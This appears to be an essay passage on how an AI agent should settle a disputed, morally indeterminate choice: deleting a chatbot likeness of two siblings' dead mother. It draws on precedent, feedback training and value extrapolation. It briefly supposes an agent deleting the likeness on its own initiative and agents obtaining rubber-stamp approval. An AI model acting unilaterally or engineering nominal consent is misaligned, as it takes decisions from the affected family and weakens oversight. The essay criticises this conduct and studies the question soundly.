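Steingrüber and Baum think experts may have a justification of their own. One decision rule for people who are unsure which moral view is correct tells them to maximise expected choiceworthiness. They give each view a weight, multiply it by how good or bad that view considers an option, and add up the results. Suppose an expert gives a weight of 0.7 to the view that the likeness is property, which rates deletion at +1, and 0.3 to the view that it deserves respect, which rates deletion at −4. Deleting then scores

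0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−4) = −0.5,

and if keeping the likeness scores 0, the agent should keep it. The expert hasn't proved either view, but has given a reason for the choice that anyone can check.

This works less well if the question is indeterminate. Neither view is true in that case, so 0.7 can't be the probability that one of them is. It could stand for the share of people who hold the view, but then the expert is in effect polling the public and might as well do so openly.

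In practice an expert won't be certain that the question has no correct answer. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it has one. Deleting then scores 0.1 × (−0.5) = −0.05, because in the other 90% of cases neither option is better. The rule still favours keeping the likeness, and would even if both siblings had agreed to let an aunt decide and she had chosen deletion. If respecting their agreement is worth 0.1 when no answer is correct, following the aunt adds 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. This raises the score for deletion to 0.04, making it the better option. The figures are invented, but they show that legitimacy should count for more as a correct answer becomes less likely.

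Legitimacy may also require a community. Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, argues that an AI's decisions lack authority partly because they aren't tied to the shared life of a particular community. A company that writes its model's principles alone asks everyone to trust it with political choices. He proposes that citizens draft an AI constitution and that all leading models in their jurisdiction train on it. This is attractive for likenesses of the dead, because mourning customs belong to communities. It helps less when the mourners live in different communities, such as a brother in Osaka and a sister in Dublin who have inherited the same chatbot.

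Legitimacy alone doesn't rule out a coin toss, because if both siblings agree to one, the loser has a good reason to accept the result. But the legitimacy comes from their agreement, so the result wouldn't be legitimate if an agent tossed the coin without telling them.

### Who answers for the decision

If the son makes the choice himself instead of tossing a coin, his sister can ask him to justify it. She can't show that his answer is factually wrong if no answer is correct, but she can find out whether he would stand by his reasons in other cases. If he says that a likeness is only property, she can ask whether he would let a stranger buy it. He may change his mind, and if a copy exists, he can undo what he did.

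*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), discussing people who work with drone swarms, summarises four gaps in responsibility that Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argue automated systems can create. There may be nobody to blame, nobody who can explain a decision to those it affects, nobody who can explain it to the public, and nobody in a position to prevent the harm. An agent that deletes the likeness on its own initiative could create all four. Asking the son appears to close most of them, since he can take the blame, explain the decision and say no.

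But he may have had very little control. In 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and cooling water escaped. A light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. Many accounts blamed them for the accident, although the panel had misled them. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls people in this position moral crumple zones. They are closest to the machine and take the blame for failures of the whole system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

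*Crisis Governance at the Joints* warns that this is especially likely when required human approval amounts to rubber-stamping. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly argues that in military decisions, human approval stops being a safeguard once the human treats the AI's suggestion as beyond challenge. Suppose the son has approved forty file operations that evening, and the forty-first prompt is "Remove unused companion program?" He clicks yes. The log lists him as the person who decided, and his sister blames him, even though the developer worded the prompt and the agent decided when to show it.

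Approval in name only does more harm when the question has no correct answer. If deletion were correct, a careless click to approve it would still produce the right result. Here, the main reason to follow the son's answer is that he made the decision, and that reason no longer applies if he clicked without really deciding.

Having him approve more actions wouldn't help. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* recommends that people control a mission's purpose, its limits and the morally significant classifications, rather than every movement of a drone. Here, that would mean asking the siblings how the agent should classify the likeness before anyone orders a deletion. If they classify it as a keepsake that neither may destroy alone, the agent can follow that rule without asking for approval late in the evening.

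*Human-controllable AI* (2025) points out that a person also has to understand what the system is doing to be able to intervene effectively. The son needs to know that "companion program" means his mother's likeness, that his sister objects and that he can keep a copy, but he doesn't need to know how the agent works. The log should record what the agent showed him as well as what he clicked, and it should go to someone who can act on it. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* notes that an explanation creates only an appearance of accountability if nobody can review or correct the decision.

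Each party can then be held responsible for what it controlled. The son is responsible for choosing deletion if he saw the alternatives, and the developer is responsible for the wording and for what the agent left out. Developers may resist this division, so a law or a contract probably needs to enforce it.

### How courts decide without a precedent

A decision can also guide later ones. Courts regularly face cases that no statute or earlier ruling settles. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a rule banning vehicles from a park. The rule clearly applies to cars, but its words don't determine whether it applies to roller skates. Hart thought that in such a case the judge makes "a fresh choice between open alternatives". *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares these judges with AI models, which also have to extend past examples to new situations.

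The judge has to give reasons, which later judges can use. From a coin toss, they would learn only who won. Suppose a court rules that the son may not erase the only copy, because one heir shouldn't destroy a keepsake that another still uses. A year later, a man wants to delete a chatbot of his former wife, who is alive and also wants it deleted, but their daughter wants to keep it. The second judge can see from the first court's reasons that its ruling was about heirs, and nobody has inherited anything here. She may still protect the daughter, but she will need a different reason.

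A precedent can give an indeterminate question an answer that people have reason to respect, even though the first ruling could have gone the other way. A country can choose to have people drive on the left or the right, but once it has chosen, a driver who ignores the choice is making a mistake. Likewise, once families rely on the ruling about keepsakes, a court that ignored it would upset their plans and treat similar people differently.

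Ronald Dworkin disagreed with Hart. He held that a judge should look for the interpretation that fits past decisions and shows the law in its best moral light. On his view, a judge can be right or wrong even in a hard case, and fewer questions are indeterminate than Hart supposed. But Dworkin conceded that when values conflict, a judge ultimately relies on something closer to instinct than to analysis, and two careful judges could have different instincts about a talking likeness.

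Cass Sunstein puts more weight on particular cases. He uses the term "incompletely theorized agreement" for cases where people agree on a result and a narrow reason for it without agreeing on anything deeper. The sister and her brother might both accept a rule against destroying shared keepsakes while still disagreeing about what the likeness is. She might accept it because she thinks the likeness deserves respect, and he might because he would want the rule to protect their father's letters.

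### From one answer to a million homes

The son's answer could also become a precedent without a judge, because one common way to train a model on human feedback would turn it into a general rule, roughly as follows.

1. The son says "delete". The log records the question, his answer and the deletion, but not his reasons.
2. The developer collects many such logs and labels the deletion as something the user approved.
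3. It trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict which actions people approve.
4. It trains the agent to prefer actions that the reward model scores highly, so the agent becomes more inclined to delete a likeness over a relative's objection.
5. Copies of the new agent do this in other homes. They are now more confident, so they ask less often.
6. People get used to the practice. Their later answers enter the next round of training and look like independent support for it.

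A single answer would usually have a negligible effect among millions. It matters more when a question is so new that the data contain only a few examples, or when developers deliberately build on individual cases. Caputo describes a University of Washington project that builds on cases in this way. The researchers took legal questions from a Reddit forum and from existing case studies, and asked experts which features of each case, such as the user's age, would change the right response. A language model then wrote variations on the original cases, and members of the public judged how an AI should respond to them. If a developer did this with the son's case and varied five features with four values each, there would be 4⁵ = 1,024 cases.

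The researchers had not yet trained a model on their collection when Caputo wrote. In their method, the public judges the variations, so the son's answer wouldn't automatically apply to all of them. But the first case still determines which questions people consider. A collection that started with a son who wants deletion would contain many cases about sons and daughters who want deletion, and perhaps none about a mother who asked for a chatbot of herself.

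A model may also learn something that nobody intended. Caputo points out that any two cases are alike in countless ways, and developers can't fully predict which similarities a model will rely on. From the son's answer, it might learn that account holders outrank relatives, that people in mourning want reminders removed, or that objections don't count unless someone repeats them. The court would at least have written an opinion telling later judges which of these it meant. The sister would also have had a lawyer and a right of appeal, and everyone would have known that the ruling might affect other families, whereas the son thought he was deciding only about his own mother.

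### Keeping the answer open to revision

Developers could have the agent record the reasons for a decision, as courts do. It could ask the son why he chose deletion and store his answer with the case. If he says that his mother hated being recorded, the case supports deletion only where the dead person also hated being recorded. People sometimes invent reasons after they decide, so a later reader should treat his answer as the stated basis for the decision, not necessarily the real cause.

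Developers could also keep the decision's scope narrow. They could record that it covers only a chatbot without feelings, made from a dead person's private messages, when that person left no instructions and two adult children disagree. An agent that meets a case outside those limits would have to ask again. This is less convenient, but other people would have little reason to accept a broad rule based on one family's answer.

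Expiry dates would help because people tend to leave old rules in place. Legislatures sometimes pass laws that lapse unless they vote to renew them. A decision about likenesses could lapse after two years, when more people will have lived with them. This is easier if the agent looks up decisions in a separate file, because the developer can delete an entry. It is very hard to cleanly remove an example's influence once training has spread it across a model's billions of parameters.

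After that, somebody has to decide again, and people who have only ever seen agents delete likenesses may no longer consider anything else. Agents could guard against this by still asking a random 5% of families without suggesting a default. That would bother some grieving people, but it would show whether opinion had changed.

Even courts with strong traditions of precedent sometimes reverse themselves. In 1993 Sunstein listed *Roe v. Wade*, the American abortion ruling, among the fixed points of constitutional law, and in 2022 the Supreme Court overruled it. The reversal showed how much overturning a precedent can harm people who have relied on it. An AI developer could reverse a rule for millions of families in one software update, with no hearing and perhaps no announcement. It is therefore not enough for a rule to be easy to revise; people also need to know when it changes and why.

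### Has the arbitrary choice only moved?

A sceptic could object that if nothing makes deletion better than keeping, the son's choice is as arbitrary as the agent's would have been. Asking him only moves an arbitrary choice from a machine to a person and makes it look respectable. The agent, or its developer, also had to choose whom to ask. If no fact settles whether the son, both siblings or an assembly should decide, the machine has still made an arbitrary choice. Steingrüber and Baum's bootstrapping problem has the same structure.

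The best reply is that "arbitrary" has two meanings. A choice may be arbitrary because no fact requires it, or because whoever made it had no reasons and answered to nobody. When parents name a child, their choice is arbitrary only in the first sense. No name is correct, but most people would object if the hospital's computer picked one, even a nice one. The parents can explain that they named their daughter after her grandmother. They will live with her and with what she thinks of the name, and the choice matters to them partly because they made it.

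The siblings are in a similar position, since the likeness is of their mother and they will live with the result. The agent can therefore reasonably leave the choice to them, although their answer will be no more correct than its own.

This only partly answers the question of whom to ask. People broadly agree that parents name children, but not on who decides about a shared likeness. In practice, the regress can stop at any procedure that those involved accept. If the siblings both trust their aunt, she can decide without anyone having to justify her authority. If they can't agree on any procedure, the agent or the law has to impose one, and some arbitrariness remains.

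It also matters who makes the choice, because a developer's choice would apply in every home, while families can choose differently. But the sceptic is right that asking achieves almost nothing when a son has no view and clicks whichever button is nearer. Tossing a coin would then be more honest, if both siblings had agreed to it.

### Extending human concepts

Carlsmith suggests that an unsure AI could often "just ask us", but his essay is mainly about a different approach, which he calls human-like philosophy. He wants AIs to extend concepts such as manipulation to new cases in ways people would endorse. Philosophers often adjust their general principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two fit together, a state known as reflective equilibrium. An AI could do something similar with concepts such as honesty, harm or respect for the dead.

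Carlsmith says "human-like" instead of "correct" because he thinks there may be no objectively correct way to extend human practice, at least in ethics. His example is whether people may use pigs in medical experiments. Different ways of extending existing moral practice could lead to different answers, with no fact that makes one of them correct. People might still care that an AI extends their practice the way they would.

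In the chatbot case, such an agent would work out what the siblings would conclude after careful thought, then act on that. This has advantages over asking the son on a bad evening. The result wouldn't depend on his mood or on which words he read first, and it could take account of considerations he would need a year to discover.

*Can AI do philosophy?*, by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, is more optimistic still. It gives about 60% odds that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions, and says AIs will probably get closer to those answers than humans do even if they fall short. It also argues that the AI's task would be easier if moral facts are facts about what people would value under ideal conditions, because people can verify what someone would care about in other circumstances.

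They can verify some of it, because the agent could predict what the son will think next week and then check. But nobody can give him ten years of calm reflection, perfect information and no grief, and then ask him what he thinks. Bentham's Bulldog proposes building several AIs that reason in different ways and trusting them where they agree. Their agreement is reasonable evidence on a question with an answer, but if the question has none, it may show only that the models learned from the same human writing.

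Wei Dai thinks Carlsmith understates the difficulty. He says people lack a good explicit understanding of what philosophy is or should be, which makes it hard to teach. He worries that AIs will surpass humans in most areas while their philosophy lags behind or is distorted, and that by then it might be too late to stop. He later saw a narrow way out, in which the AIs realise they are bad at philosophy and understand what follows from that. He doesn't expect this to happen by default. Another commenter observed that humans have also produced worldviews like that of the Aztecs, so a human-like philosophy could still be one that most people today would reject.

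Carlsmith's plan is more gradual than this criticism may suggest. He would first build AIs that follow instructions and don't go rogue, then use them to help with the more delicate philosophical work. But he says some questions can't wait, especially what counts as manipulation.

### Value extrapolation

Armstrong, who collected the morally underdefined situations described at the beginning, has a similar aim. He uses the term value extrapolation for extending human values to situations people have never faced, and has called a full understanding of it necessary and almost sufficient for aligning AI. In 2026 he described it as a process in which a person first notices that a situation is unfamiliar, then works out which concepts are relevant, and finally weighs them to reach a verdict. He thinks language models are good at the weighing but weak at the earlier stages.

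Armstrong's example comes from a story in which Plato defined a human as a featherless biped and Diogenes held up a plucked chicken in reply. Armstrong told a current Claude model that Diogenes was gripping a small, pale fellow by the neck and arguing that he was too stupid to be human. The model answered that the fellow was clearly human and missed the possibility that he might be the chicken. Similarly, an agent that read "unused companion program" in a file list could reason well about storage and never notice that it was deciding about somebody's mother.

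One informal test doesn't show much about language models in general. As a commenter pointed out, the people watching Diogenes could see the chicken, while the model had only a few words to go on. Many people who read only Armstrong's sentence would probably make the same mistake. Still, the example shows how much depends on choosing the right concepts before any weighing starts.

Armstrong would include keeping humans informed and in control among the values that the AI starts with. Even an AI that only recognised unfamiliar situations could stop and ask a human, and one that also identified the relevant concepts could ask a better question. But in the long run, he wants an AI that can extend values without depending on human help.

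Armstrong hopes to test whether an AI extends human values at least as well as any human would, and to some extent prove that it does. A commenter asked how anyone could verify this. The difficulty is serious because Armstrong himself says that values lack the kind of ground truth that empirical claims have. Developers can check whether an AI notices that the term "companion program" hides something important, but if there is no correct way to extend respect for the dead to talking likenesses, they can only check whether people accept the AI's extension, which requires asking those people.

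### Whose way of reflecting?

Both proposals also need human judgment earlier, to choose a method of reflection. Suppose the son looks for a principle, tests it on other cases, and gives up feelings that don't fit. His sister talks to her family, visits the grave, and trusts the feelings that remain after a year. An agent using his method might predict that both siblings would accept deleting the likeness, while an agent using hers might predict that both would keep it. Each sibling could think the other's method leaves out what matters most.

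The agent also has to decide how long the imagined reflection lasts, what the siblings learn during it, whom they talk to and which convictions they may abandon. Information alone doesn't settle these choices. A son may reach one view after ten imagined years with philosophers and another after ten years raising children, and neither view is obviously more his own.

Carlsmith recognises that different people might extend the same values in different ways, and compares the question of whose philosophy an AI should follow to the question of whom it should be aligned with. He doesn't try to answer either. If the agent chooses the method of reflection itself, it makes the kind of choice that asking was supposed to leave to people, and the choice is harder to see because the result looks like the siblings' own opinion. If people choose the method, the agent defers to them about how to reflect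 instead of about whether to delete.

Deferring at that level is useful because one decision about method covers many cases, and people can make it before they know which side it will favour. But they may not understand what they are agreeing to. The son could sincerely approve of "what I would think after long reflection" and then be appalled by the result. He might be resisting a good argument, or the method might have turned him into someone whose views he has no reason to adopt.

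For that reason the agent should present its extrapolation as a proposal, explain the steps that led to it, and let the siblings refuse it. It could say it expects them both to prefer keeping a copy that neither can run alone, because each has objected to losing control of their mother's words. They may agree that this describes them, or tell the agent it has misunderstood the family.
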